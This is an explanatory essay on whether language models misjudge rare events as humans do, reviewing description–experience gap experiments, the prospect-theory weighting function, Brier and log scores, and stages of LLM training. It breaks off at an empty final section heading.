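# Do language models trained on descriptions misjudge rare events the way humans do?

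## Rare events, probability judgements and how language models are trained

A rare event here usually means an outcome with a probability of 10% or less. How people misjudge such events depends partly on how they learned the odds. People who read the odds tend to act as if the event were more likely than it is, while people who have seen only a series of past outcomes tend to act as if it were less likely. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn about the world mostly from text, so researchers have begun to test them for the same distortions.

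People can give the same rare risk too much or too little weight, depending on whether they learn about it from descriptions or from experience. For example, between 2 and 16 of every 10,000 children vaccinated against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) have a febrile seizure, a convulsion that comes with fever. In *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, Hertwig and Wulff (2021) imagine two people weighing that risk. A first-time parent who has only read about the vaccine gives the risk too much weight and leans towards refusing the shot. A physician who ignores the statistics and relies on experience with their own patients gives it too little weight. At 2 seizures per 10,000 shots, the physician would need to give 3,466 shots for an even chance of seeing at least one seizure, and 23,024 for a 99% chance. After 1,000 shots, the chance of having seen none is still about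 82%. A physician who had just seen a child have a seizure might overweight the risk for a while, as the parent does. Hertwig and Wulff extrapolated from laboratory choices between gambles and did not measure what parents or physicians decide.

The parent makes a decision from description, a choice made after being told the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The physician makes a decision from experience, a choice based on past outcomes without stated probabilities. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues give everyday examples of both in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. People can decide from description when they read a weather forecast or a drug-package insert, but they rely on experience when crossing a busy street because nobody has a table of the odds.

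### Errors of belief and errors of choice

The parent might overestimate the risk, believing that seizures are more common than they are, perhaps after an evening of reading one seizure story after another online. Or the parent might overweight it, knowing the correct figure but still choosing as if it were higher. Hertwig and Erev, in *The description–experience gap in risky choice*, treat overestimation and overweighting as separate mental processes, and a person can do either without the other.

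Researchers can easily get people to overweight a rare event in a laboratory without overestimating its probability. Someone who is told that a gamble offers a 1% chance of $200 has no need to estimate the probability. The gamble is worth $2 on average. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992), 25 graduate students made a series of choices between this gamble and sure amounts. The median student valued it at $10, even though the screen displayed its average value.

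Barron and Yechiam (2009) tested the reverse case in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*. They had 24 students choose 100 times between two unmarked buttons. One button always lost 3 points. The other had a 15% chance (a little above the 10% line) of losing 20 points and otherwise lost nothing, so both lost 3 points on average. After every choice the students saw the result for each button, and in the second half they also estimated the chance of the big loss in the next round. Their average estimate was 27%, which implies an average loss of 5.4 points a round. Anyone who believed that estimate and cared only about points should have avoided the risky button, yet the students picked it 80% of the time. Fifteen of the 24 both overestimated the chance of the big loss and underweighted it in their choices.

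Another of Barron and Yechiam's experiments counts against explaining those choices by a taste for gambling instead of underweighting. To test whether people overestimate rare events in general or only bad ones, they made the rare outcome a good one, offering students a choice between a 15% chance of 18 points and a sure 2.7 points. The students pressed the risky button only 23% of the time, less often than people who simply liked risk would have, even though they put the chance of the prize at 21%.

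Researchers disagree about how far people's choices diverge from their beliefs about rare events. Even in the original experiments, students who thought the loss more likely tended to take the risk less. Szollosi, Liang and Konstantinidis (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, concluded that people's choices do follow from their beliefs, but that those beliefs are wrong about the environment because people see patterns in sequences that have none. *The impact of descriptions and incentives*, a replication, found both underweighting and overestimation again, though both were weaker when the experimenters paid for accurate estimates. The probability people state therefore depends somewhat on how and why they are asked. Researchers still need to measure beliefs and choices separately, both in people and in language models.

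### The weighting function

Tversky and Kahneman's theory of choice, cumulative prospect theory, has a curve for overweighting. In the theory a person multiplies the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of by its probability. For a gamble with one possible prize, the weight of a stated probability p is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ (gamma) is a number that researchers estimate from choices. The median estimate for the 25 students was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

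For a 1% chance of a gain, with γ = 0.61, p^γ is 0.0603 and (1 − p)^γ is 0.9939. Their sum is 1.0542, which gives 1.0903 when raised to the power 1/0.61. Dividing 0.0603 by 1.0903 gives 0.055, so a 1% chance carries a weight of about 5.5%. The same steps give a 0.1% chance a weight of about 1.4%. The rarer event is overweighted more in proportion, since its weight is about 14 times its probability, compared with about 5.5 times for the 1% chance.

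| Stated probability | Weight, γ = 0.61 | Weight, γ = 0.69 | Weight, γ = 1 | Weight, γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 18.6% | 17.0% | 10% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 42.1% | 45.4% | 50% | 44.5% |
| 90% | 71.2% | 77.5% | 90% | 92.6% |

At γ = 1 the weight equals the probability and there is no distortion. Below 1, small probabilities count for too much and large ones for too little; with γ = 0.61 the changeover comes at about one in three. Above 1, small probabilities count for too little, as they seem to for the physician. (The 1.5 in the table is only an illustration.)

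Tversky and Kahneman found that the curve fits well between 5% and 95%, so the weights for 1% and 0.1% are extrapolations. They write that very small probabilities "can be either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether", and no single smooth curve can represent both. A choice also shows only the combined effect of the probability weight and how much the person values the money, so an estimate of γ depends on what the researcher assumes about the value of money. Finally, the curve was fitted to choices where people were told the odds. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), which compares models with people in repeated choices, describes underweighting of rare events as one of the most robust findings when people choose from experience. A model with γ near 0.61 would therefore resemble people who read the odds, rather than people in general.

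### Calibration and scores

Beliefs about probability can be tested for calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events a forecaster calls 30% likely, about 30% should occur. Calibration is slow to check for rare events. If a model correctly gives a probability of 1% to each of 100 unrelated events, there is still a 37% chance that none of them happens, in which case a forecast of zero would look more accurate. Calibration also doesn't measure every part of a forecaster's skill. In a town where it rains one day in ten, a forecaster who says 10% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

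Scoring rules grade forecasts one at a time. The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is (q − x)², where q is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squares for "rain" and "no rain" together, so the original scale runs from 0 to 2. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens scores minus infinity. Researchers often flip the sign and treat the result as a penalty. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that both conventions are in use, so it is worth checking whether higher or lower scores are better.

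Both scores are proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a proper rule as one under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they hold. If the true probability is p, the expected Brier score of a forecast q is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero only when q equals p. Brier warned weather forecasters that anyone was "fooling nobody but himself" if he put down only 0% and 100% without the skill to justify it.

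The two scores treat rare events very differently, though. Here are the expected penalties for an event with a true probability of 1%:

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0100 | infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.00998 | 0.070 |
| 1% | 0.00990 | 0.056 |
| 5.5% | 0.0119 | 0.085 |

Assigning zero probability to an event with a 1% chance adds 0.0001 to the expected Brier score. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains that the Brier penalty for a small error of a given size is the same at every probability, while the log score's penalty grows in proportion to 1/(p(1 − p)) and so is about 25 times as large near 1% as near 50%. A low average Brier score on rare events is therefore weak evidence of skill, because a forecaster who always answers "never" also gets one. MacKay also sees no fair way to compare scores from different sets of events.

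### How developers train a language model

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers set the function's internal numbers, called parameters, in several stages.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs the model over a huge collection of web pages, books and computer code. At each position, an algorithm applies the log score described above to the probability the model gave the actual next token, then adjusts the parameters slightly to improve that score. Because the log score is proper, a model does best when its probabilities match how often words follow one another in its training text. Suppose a third of all documents about a child just home from an MMR shot go on to mention a seizure. The model's best estimate of the probability that such a document will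 mention one is then about one in three, whatever the rate of seizures among real children.

Next, the developer collects questions with good answers, written by people or other models, and trains the model to imitate the answers. This stage uses the same penalty as before on different text. The model learns the form of a helpful reply, along with any probabilities in the example answers, whether or not they are correct.

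In preference training, human or model judges compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer typically trains a reward model to predict those picks, then adjusts the language model towards answers the reward model rates highly. The reward for a stated probability therefore depends on whether it looks right to a judge, and the probability isn't checked against what happens.

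The last stage uses tasks whose results a computer can check, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing a program that must pass a set of tests, and the developer rewards the attempts that succeed. This is a large part of how developers make reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers can also have the model forecast real events and use a proper score to set the reward once it is known whether each event happened. This is outcome training, the only form of training described here in which the reward for a stated probability comes directly from what happened. Not all developers follow this order strictly, and some repeat or mix stages.

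A finished chatbot's behaviour may come from any of these stages. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) studied risky choices by 20 models. It included open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, at different stages of training, because comparing them helps to show which stage a behaviour came from.

### Experience of words, descriptions of events

A language model learns from description in two ways. Its training text describes events, and a prompt can describe a particular gamble and state the odds. Human experiments on decisions from description are comparable to the prompt, but they have no equivalent of the training text because every participant had also experienced events directly.

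Pretraining, however, is much like learning from experience. The model predicts the next token, sees the actual one and adjusts its parameters, trillions of times, and no one tells it the odds. This resembles pressing an unmarked button and watching what it pays, except that the model samples text. A model trained on 10,000 articles about a vaccine learns from what writers chose to write, whereas a physician who gives 10,000 shots learns from the children who receive them. Hertwig and Wulff regard description and experience as two ends of a continuum, with stories nearer to experience than statistics are, and a model's training text contains plenty of both. A list of past outcomes in a prompt is a similar hybrid. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* compares such lists with stated odds and uses the term "description–history gap", avoiding the word "experience".

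So the human findings do not yield one prediction for models. The simplest is that models overweight rare events because they learned from text written by people, who overweight rare events when they read about them. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) argues this way about a related bias, the tendency to gamble more when a choice looks like a loss, and holds that models that acquired human language "thereby acquired the bias". Mistaken beliefs could produce a similar result. If writers mention rare events more often than they happen (reporting bias), a model may overestimate their probability even if it weights stated odds perfectly.

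If training on text resembles learning from experience, we would instead expect language models to underweight rare events. But psychologists attribute much of this effect in humans to their reliance on small samples, and models train on a vast sample of text. The analogy might hold only for hazards that few documents mention, or not at all.

A model trained on checkable problems may have had so much practice at arithmetic that it multiplies each payoff in a gamble by its probability, adds the results and picks the gamble with the larger total, which amounts to γ = 1. It could then choose without distortion between gambles with stated probabilities and still be badly wrong about how often the MMR vaccine causes a seizure, because the calculation doesn't involve estimating probabilities.

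## People who are told the odds and people who sample them

In 2004 Hertwig and colleagues offered 100 students at the Technion in Haifa the same gambles in one of two forms. Half of the students read the payoffs and their probabilities on a screen. The other half saw two unmarked buttons and could press either one as often as they liked, at no cost. Each press showed one randomly drawn outcome. Once they felt confident, they picked a button for one final draw that paid real money.

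In each group, 25 students chose between the options in each of six pairs. Every gamble in the table pays nothing if the stated outcome doesn't occur.

| Option with the rare outcome | Alternative | Rare outcome | Chose it after reading the odds | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 | 3 for sure | Winning nothing (20%) | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | Winning 4 (20%) | 64% | 44% |
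| 10% chance of losing 32 | Losing 3 for sure | Losing 32 (10%) | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Losing 3 for sure | Losing nothing (20%) | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of 32 | 3 for sure | Winning 32 (10%) | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | Winning 32 (2.5%) | 64% | 12% |

Students who sampled were more willing than those told the odds to take an option whose rare outcome was bad, and less willing to take one whose rare outcome was good. All six differences went this way, averaging 36 percentage points, and all but the one in the second row were statistically significant. Hertwig and colleagues counted outcomes with a probability of up to 20% as rare, but the pattern also holds for the three pairs where the rare outcome had a probability of 10% or less, with differences of 28 to 52 points.

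This shows that the two groups differ, but it doesn't quite show that readers overweight rare events and samplers underweight them. The 10% chance of 32 is worth 3.2 points on average, slightly more than the sure 3, and 48% of the readers took it. People who multiplied each payoff by its probability but differed a little in how much they disliked risk could have split the same way.

Barron and Erev had found a similar pattern in 2003 with a different procedure. Their participants chose between two buttons hundreds of times and saw what they earned after each press, so they had to learn while they were earning. When the choice was between an 80% chance of 4 and a sure 3, 63% took the gamble, compared with 20% in an earlier study by Kahneman and Tversky that stated the odds. Barron and Yechiam list more of the results. People took a 10% chance of 32 over a sure 3 in 28% of rounds, and a 10%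 chance of losing 32 over a sure loss of 3 in 60%. They took a 90% chance of 10 over a sure 9 in 56% of rounds, and a 90% chance of losing 10 over a sure loss of 9 in 37%. Underweighting the rare outcome accounts for all four results. Caution about gains and risk-seeking about losses could explain only the first two, because the last two show the opposite attitude to risk.

The students who sampled in 2004 made only one choice that counted, but their choice rates correlated at 0.93 with those from Barron and Erev's repeated game. This suggests that repetition didn't produce Barron and Erev's findings, although someone who expects to play hundreds of rounds might reasonably care less about an occasional bad result.

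### The size of the gap

Later studies found a smaller difference. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig pooled the raw data from 80 data sets, which included 45,239 choices by 4,400 people who sampled and 31,353 choices by 2,208 people who read the odds. The average gap was 9.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the original figure, and it was in the expected direction in 21 of the 33 data sets that allowed a direct comparison.

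That average depends heavily on which problems researchers used. The gap was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a sure amount, and it grew as the rare outcome became rarer. It almost vanished when they chose between two gambles. Only 28% of the pooled choices involved a sure amount, and two studies supplied more than half of the choices between two gambles.

The near-zero figure for two gambles is partly a result of how choices are scored. In a pair such as a 20% chance of 4 and a 25% chance of 3, both prizes are fairly unlikely, so a person who neglects unlikely outcomes has little reason to prefer either option. The usual score is based only on the rarer prize. Wulff and colleagues also checked how often choices matched the predictions of Tversky and Kahneman's theory, which accounts for both prizes, and they still found a gap, though a smaller one. In the 2004 experiment,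 a pair of gambles tied with one other pair of options for the largest difference, but one of the gambles' prizes was ten times rarer than the other.

Paying people according to their choices made no detectable difference to the gap. It did narrow somewhat as people worked through more problems.

### What small samples leave out

The students who sampled in 2004 pressed the buttons a median of 15 times per problem, or about seven per button. If one button has a 5% chance of paying a prize, about 70% of people who press it seven times never see the prize (0.95^7 = 0.698). About 26% see it once, so for them it came up one time in seven, or 14% of the time. The remaining 4% see it at least twice.

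The samples are unbiased on average. If we add up everyone's presses, the prize still appears 5% of the time, because the few people who see it see it more often than that. But each person decides based only on their own presses, and most have never seen the prize.

If the prize is now 24 points and the alternative is a sure 1 point, the gamble is worth 1.2 points on average, so people who knew the odds and only wanted the higher average would all take it. If samplers also choose whichever button has given them more points on average, the 70% who saw only zeros take the sure point and the other 30% take the gamble. The share who gamble is then 70 percentage points lower among samplers than among people told the odds, even though nobody has misjudged what they saw or given it the wrong weight.

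More presses help, but slowly if the outcome is very rare. The table gives the chance of never seeing it.

| Number of draws | 10% outcome | 5% outcome | 1% outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 48% | 70% | 93% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 8% | 61% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 0.6% | 37% |

The choices in 2004 fit this explanation well. Averaged across the problems, 78% of samplers saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. For the 10% chance of 32, 18 of the 25 students never saw the prize. Of the 19 who saw it less often than expected, one chose that button, compared with four of the other six. In the problem with a 10% chance of losing 32, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13. In the larger pool of data, people who could stop when they liked drew a median of 20 times, and in 36% of problems they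 never saw at least one possible outcome.

One reason people stop so early, even though each press takes only a few seconds, may be that small samples make choices look easier than they are. Wulff and colleagues found that the options' average payoffs differed by about 40% in the samples people drew, compared with 19% in the gambles that other people read about. Someone who has seen one button always pay 3 and the other always pay nothing has little reason to keep looking.

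### Whether accurate samples close the gap

If small samples were the only cause, the gap should disappear once people see the rare outcome as often as its probability implies. *The psychology and rationality of decisions from experience* (Hertwig, 2011) reviews several tests of this. In one, Hau and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by ten. People then drew a median of 33 times instead of 11, and the gap fell from 27 points to 13. But when the experimenters required 100 draws, the gap was still 17 points. Ungemach and colleagues had people draw 80 times from sequences arranged to match the true probabilities exactly, and found a gap of 15 points.

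Another approach is to pair each person who samples with someone who reads a description of exactly what the sampler saw. Rakow and colleagues found that this removed the gap. In a later study by Hau and colleagues, the gap was absent after five draws but present at 50. The pairing has a flaw when samples are small. If the sampler saw only zeros from one button and only threes from the other, the reader has to choose between a certain 0 and a certain 3, and everybody takes the 3 however they weight probabilities.

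Wulff and colleagues avoided this difficulty by looking only at cases where people happened to draw an accurate sample, with the observed frequency within a tenth of the true probability. They had enough of these cases to examine six problems, and a gap remained in five. Small samples therefore explain much of the gap when people choose when to stop sampling, but probably not all of it.

They also can't be the direct cause in a version of the repeated game where the screen shows the result of both buttons after every round. Hertwig and Erev point out that rare events still have too little influence after a hundred of these rounds. However, people may consult only a few of the hundred outcomes they have seen. Hertwig and Erev also describe a tournament in which teams of researchers submitted models to predict new choices. The leading models of decisions from experience all assumed that a person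 recalls about five past outcomes for each option and picks the option that did better among them. An event with a 5% chance is missing from five recalled outcomes 77% of the time.

### Recency and belief

People might also give recent outcomes too much weight. Hertwig describes a model in which a person keeps a running value A for each option and revises it after every draw:

A(t) = (1 − ω) × A(t − 1) + ω × x(t), where ω = (1/t)^φ

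Here t is the number of draws so far, x(t) is the latest outcome and φ (phi) sets how much extra weight recent draws get. With φ = 1 the running value is an ordinary average, so each of 20 draws counts for 5%. With φ = 0.5 the twentieth draw counts for 22% and the fifth for about 0.2%. A rare outcome is unlikely to be among the last few draws, so it usually has little influence.

In a 2004 study, the second half of each student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted 59%. Later studies had conflicting results, and Wulff and colleagues found that this was because recent draws mattered more only when people could decide when to stop. The effect was absent when the experimenter fixed the number of draws, even though those sequences were often longer and forgetting should have made it stronger. This may be because people who can choose stop once the latest draws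 have convinced them, so those draws match their choice. The gap between people who are told the odds and people who sample them also appears when the number of draws is fixed, so recency is unlikely to explain the part of the gap that small samples don't.

Samplers also don't seem to underestimate how often the rare outcome occurred. When researchers asked them for estimates, their answers were about right or slightly too high. The students in Barron and Yechiam's experiment likewise overestimated the 15% chance of a loss, but usually took the risk anyway. They thought a loss was less likely right after they had just had one, estimating the chance at 18%, compared with 28% after a round without a loss. Yet over the whole game they took the risk less often after a loss, in 56% of rounds compared with 77%.

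Most rounds do not follow a loss, so this pattern usually raises estimates and reduces caution. It can't be the full explanation, because even the estimate just after a loss was above 15%. Barron and Yechiam suggest two further causes. The first is that random errors push estimates of small probabilities up on average, because there is more room for error above a low number than below it. The second is that choices may depend on a few remembered rounds. Two rounds recalled at random would contain no loss 72% of the time, which is not far from the rate at which students took the risk.

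Szollosi and colleagues blame both errors on imaginary patterns, and the belief that a loss is less likely to follow another loss is an example. They also hold that choices follow from beliefs, which fits less well with the students being most careful when they thought a loss was least likely. The evidence for that caution is weak, because in the half of the game where the students gave estimates, they took the risk in 74% of rounds after a loss and 81% of other rounds, a difference that could be due to chance.

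Both errors appeared again when Barron and Yechiam had 40 more students play 400 rounds and paid them for one round picked at random. In the second half of the game, the students estimated the chance of the worse result at 22% on average, when it was actually 15%, and they pressed the risky button 81% of the time.

### Four causes in one experiment

These studies used different gambles and procedures, so the strengths of the causes are hard to compare. Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, tested four causes in a single design. Each gamble was a deck of virtual cards in two colours, with a payoff attached to each colour. The researchers randomly assigned their 198 participants at the University of Nottingham to five groups.

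| Group | What people learned about the deck | Cause it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The percentage of each colour | (baseline) |
| Full deck with record | All 40 cards, one at a time; they knew this was the whole deck, and a record stayed on screen | Format |
| Full deck, no record | The same, but without the record | Memory |
| Full deck, status unknown | All 40 cards with the record, but nobody told them it was the whole deck | Ambiguity |
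| Partial deck | Only 18 cards, with a record | Sampling error |

Many people dislike ambiguity, meaning they prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds. Samplers never know the odds for certain, so this preference alone would make them avoid gambles generally. But in the 2004 study, samplers took the 80% chance of 4 far more often than the students who had read the odds.

For each gamble, participants made five choices between the gamble and a sure amount. The sure amount began at the gamble's average value, then moved up or down depending on their answers. For a 10% chance of £16, a participant might see £1.60, 80p, 40p, 60p and 70p in turn, which would put their valuation at 65p.

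Cubitt and colleagues first analysed only the opening choice for each gamble with a rare outcome (a probability of 2.5%, 5% or 10%). Choices consistent with overweighting the rare outcome were 9.35 percentage points more common among people who read the odds than among people who saw cards, almost the same as the average gap in the meta-analysis. Format, memory and ambiguity each moved choices in the expected direction, but none had a statistically significant effect alone. Sampling error had a significant effect when the 18 cards contained too few of the rare colour. A second measure, based on all five choices, led to the same conclusion. On its scale, the effect of having too few rare cards was 2.26, compared with 0.41 to 0.57 for format, memory and ambiguity.

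As in the arithmetic for seven draws, samples could mislead most people even if they were accurate on average. If one card in a deck of 40 is rare, 55% of people who draw 18 cards will miss it. The other 45% will see it in 5.6% of their draws, more than twice the true 2.5%. People in the experiment saw an average frequency of 2.8%.

The researchers then estimated how much weight each person gave to each probability. They first worked out how the person valued money, using seven gambles that each had a 25% chance of the better payoff, and then calculated the weights that would explain the person's other valuations. For example, if a participant values money in proportion to its amount and thinks a 5% chance of £16 is worth £1.28, the weight for that 5% chance is 1.28/16, or 8%.

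People generally gave small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little in all four groups with full information about the deck, including the three that learned about it only by watching cards. The one exception among 36 median weights was for a 2.5% chance in the group without a record. When the sample contained too few rare cards, the weights for small chances of winning fell slightly below the true probabilities, though mostly by too little to be sure of a difference. Cubitt and colleagues conclude that people tend to overweight rare events even when they learn from experience, and that small samples hide this tendency.

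Memory may still play a small part. The group without a record gave less weight to a 2.5% chance of winning than the group that read the odds (p = 0.009), although both had complete information. Removing the record had a significant effect of its own at only one of the nine probabilities tested, which is weak evidence given the number of tests. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed modest effects of memory or ambiguity.

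Cubitt and colleagues' participants knew both payoffs by the time they chose, even if they hadn't seen a card of the rare colour, whereas a student in the 2004 study who never drew the 32 didn't know it existed. The Nottingham results may therefore understate the effect of small samples when people have to learn the possible outcomes, as well as their frequencies, by sampling.

### Underweighting compared with what?

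Compared with the true probabilities, people's choices often overweight rare events learned from description and underweight those learned from experience. Researchers often summarise this work that way, but it is much less clear that people underweight rare events relative to the frequencies they have seen.

Tversky and Kahneman's curve can explain both why people overweight rare events when told the odds and why most seem to underweight them when they sample. With γ = 0.61, a person who reads that an outcome has a 5% chance gives it a weight of 13%. Suppose people with the same curve aren't told the odds and instead draw seven times from the same gamble. The 70% who never see the outcome give it no weight, so they choose as if it could not happen. The 26% who see it once, at a frequency of 14%, give it a weight of 22%. The average weight across the whole group is about 7%, which is still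 above 5%.

Researchers disagree about the shape of the curve for decisions from experience, even when they use the same data. Fox and Hadar reanalysed the 2004 choices using the frequencies that students had actually seen, and found that the usual overweighting could explain the choices reasonably well. Hau and colleagues fitted the same choices and got a γ of 0.99 for gains, which means almost no distortion. Wulff and colleagues counted 14 analyses that reported overweighting from experience, 12 that reported underweighting, and another three that found weaker overweighting from experience than from description. The studies differed in how people sampled and how the researchers fitted the curve, so some disagreement is to be expected.

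It is safer to say that people who sample usually give rare events less weight than people who read the odds, largely because most samplers have seen too few of those events. If so, someone who has seen a large, accurate sample before making a single choice should tend to overweight a rare event, though perhaps less than someone who read the odds. The common slogan predicts underweighting however large the sample. The best evidence for it comes from repeated choices with feedback, where rare events still have too little influence after a hundred rounds or more.

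### Why a stated 1% might count for more

Someone who reads "1%" may act as if the figure were higher, which small samples cannot explain. One explanation, proposed by Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025) in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, is that the brain represents a probability as a noisy signal and then makes its best guess at which probability produced it. The signal is more precise near 0% and 100% than in the middle, so people can tell 1% from 3% more easily than 49% from 51%.

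A rough calculation shows how noise raises small probabilities. Suppose the signal is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), as some earlier theories assume. For 1%, the signal is about −4.6. If noise lowers the signal by 1, the probability becomes 0.37%, and if noise raises it by 1, the probability becomes 2.7%. The two errors are the same size in the signal, but the two probabilities average 1.5%. The same asymmetry pulls large probabilities down, which gives the familiar curve.

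Tong and colleagues add two other influences. A best guess can't go below 0% or above 100%, so noise near either end pushes it inwards. People also lean towards probabilities they have come to expect. The researchers' formula for the total bias has a separate term for each of the three influences, and they argue that earlier theories each relied on only some of them.

To test the idea, they reanalysed data from 86 people who had judged what percentage of the dots in an image were a particular colour. They compared models that assumed a fixed pattern of precision with one that estimated the pattern from people's answers. That model predicted the answers best, and it put the greatest precision near 0% and 100%. They found the same pattern in the prices people gave for lotteries and in their choices between gambles. In a new experiment, the percentage of dots in the chosen colour was near one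 of two values in most images. People's expectations shifted towards those values, but the pattern of precision stayed the same.

The dot task involves no gambles and no stated odds, so the distortion does not seem to depend on reading a percentage. This fits one of Cubitt and colleagues' results, that people who could see a record of all 40 cards weighted probabilities almost exactly as people who read the odds did. The dot task also makes the distinction between overestimation and overweighting less sharp. If Tong and colleagues are right, a person could correctly repeat that a risk is 1% and still act on an internal estimate of 1.5%.

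## People who have both stated odds and feedback, and real hazards

A cyclist may have read that riding without a helmet is dangerous, but have friends who never wear one and have never had an accident. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why it's good to have smart friends* uses this example in its summary of an early experiment on people who had both a description of the risk and a sample of outcomes. A language model that learns first from text and then from how events turned out is in a similar position, so experiments of this kind are a better guide to it than experiments where people had only the odds or only a sample.

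In *Feedback Produces Divergence From Prospect Theory in Descriptive Choice*, Jessup, Bishara and Busemeyer (2008) had people choose repeatedly between a small sure amount and a gamble with a low chance of a larger prize. Everyone could read the odds, but only a randomly chosen group saw what they had won after each choice. People without this feedback leaned towards the gamble, as if they overweighted the small chance, while those with it leaned towards the sure amount.

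The group with feedback gave small chances less weight than the group without it, but not necessarily too little. In the models Jessup and colleagues fitted to each person's choices, feedback seemed to move the weights towards the true probabilities (γ towards 1).

In *Effects of feedback and complexity on repeated decisions from description*, Lejarraga and Gonzalez (2011) concluded that people ignore the stated odds once they have feedback. They compared three groups. A description group read the odds and made one choice, which the computer then played 100 times. An experience group chose 100 times between unmarked buttons and saw the results, and a mixed group did the same with the odds on the screen. One problem offered a choice between 3 points for sure and a 5% chance of 64. The mixed group chose almost exactly as the experience group did, whether the description was simple or complicated.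 Two learning models that used only the observed outcomes could account for the choices.

Viúdez, Keating and Arantes (2017), in *The description-experience gap and its relation to instructional control*, repeated the experiment with 104 students at the University of Minho. On the 5% prize, the mixed and experience groups again chose alike (p = 0.90), and the mixed group differed from the description group (p = 0.007). With only about 20 people in each group, the test could easily have missed a modest influence of the stated odds. When other students read a fuller description that included each option's average payoff, the gap on the 5% prize was too small to detect, so part of the gap may come from how people read a bare percentage.

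### When the stated odds still matter

Stated odds were of little use in these games. The gamble on 64 points averaged 3.2 points a round, barely more than the sure 3, and had to win at least five times in 100 rounds to come out ahead. About 44% of people would see fewer than five wins.

Stated odds seem to matter more when one option is clearly better. In *Instructional control in choice tasks*, Viúdez, Keating and colleagues (2022) gave 47 students in Guadalajara a choice between a button that awarded a point 40% of the time and another that awarded a point 20% or 80% of the time. Students who could read the odds picked the better button more often than students who had only feedback. The evidence is weak (p = 0.029 and 0.040 in one-sided tests), and none of the probabilities was small.

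How much descriptions help also depends on the difficulty of the task. Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2018), in *Task complexity moderates the influence of descriptions in decisions from experience*, found that descriptions added little to experience in simple games. They helped more in the Iowa Gambling Task, where people work out which of four decks of cards pay best, but less in games so complicated that the description itself was hard to follow. The same researchers' earlier modelling suggested that people discount stated odds but don't ignore them, and discount them more when the odds seem implausible given the results.

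Weiss-Cohen and colleagues also cite work by Barron, Leider and Stack in which a description changed people's behaviour because it contained something they had not learned from experience. A warning about a disaster that nobody present has lived through also gives them new information. Most passengers who run for trains never have an accident, and the signs at the station are their only reminder that one could happen. Stated odds might therefore keep more of their influence on behaviour when the rare event is a disaster than when it is a small prize, as in these games.

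### Changes that come before any feedback

In *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, Erev describes an experiment with a rare loss instead of a rare prize. People chose 25 times between losing 1 shekel for sure and a 5% chance of losing 20, with the odds on the screen. For the first five choices they saw no results, and they chose the gamble 49% of the time. After five rounds with feedback, they chose it 65% of the time. Both options lose 1 shekel on average, so the 49% is not evidence that people overweighted the rare loss, but the rise is what we would expect if feedback led them to give it less weight.

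Because the feedback always came later in the game, practice alone might have changed people's choices. *Feedback-induced attitudinal changes in risk preferences* (Nasioulas, Potier and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem in seven experiments with 540 people. In six of the experiments, people made ten choices in a row between a safer option and a gamble with a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of a prize. They could always read the odds. Sets of ten with and without feedback came in random order.

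Feedback made people gamble more, but it didn't make them better at picking the option with the higher average payoff. In the experiments where researchers told people beforehand that they would see results, people gambled more even on the first choice, before they had seen any, so learning can't explain that increase. Nasioulas and colleagues attribute it to curiosity when people see only the result of the option they pick, and to anticipated regret when they see both results.

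The extra gambling also doesn't look like underweighting of rare events in general. If people underweighted a 10% chance of a prize, they would gamble on it less. With feedback, they gambled more if they saw only their own results, and about as much as before if they saw the results of both options. However, in older data from 446 people, which Nasioulas and colleagues reanalysed, feedback did reduce gambling on unlikely prizes. When the chance of a prize was 90%, so that the rare outcome was winning nothing, feedback increased gambling whichever results people saw. The evidence on rare prizes is therefore mixed, but the experiments consistently show that feedback makes people bolder when the rare outcome is bad. Disasters are also rare bad outcomes, although they are much worse than losing 20 shekels or missing a prize.

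### A written record of what happened

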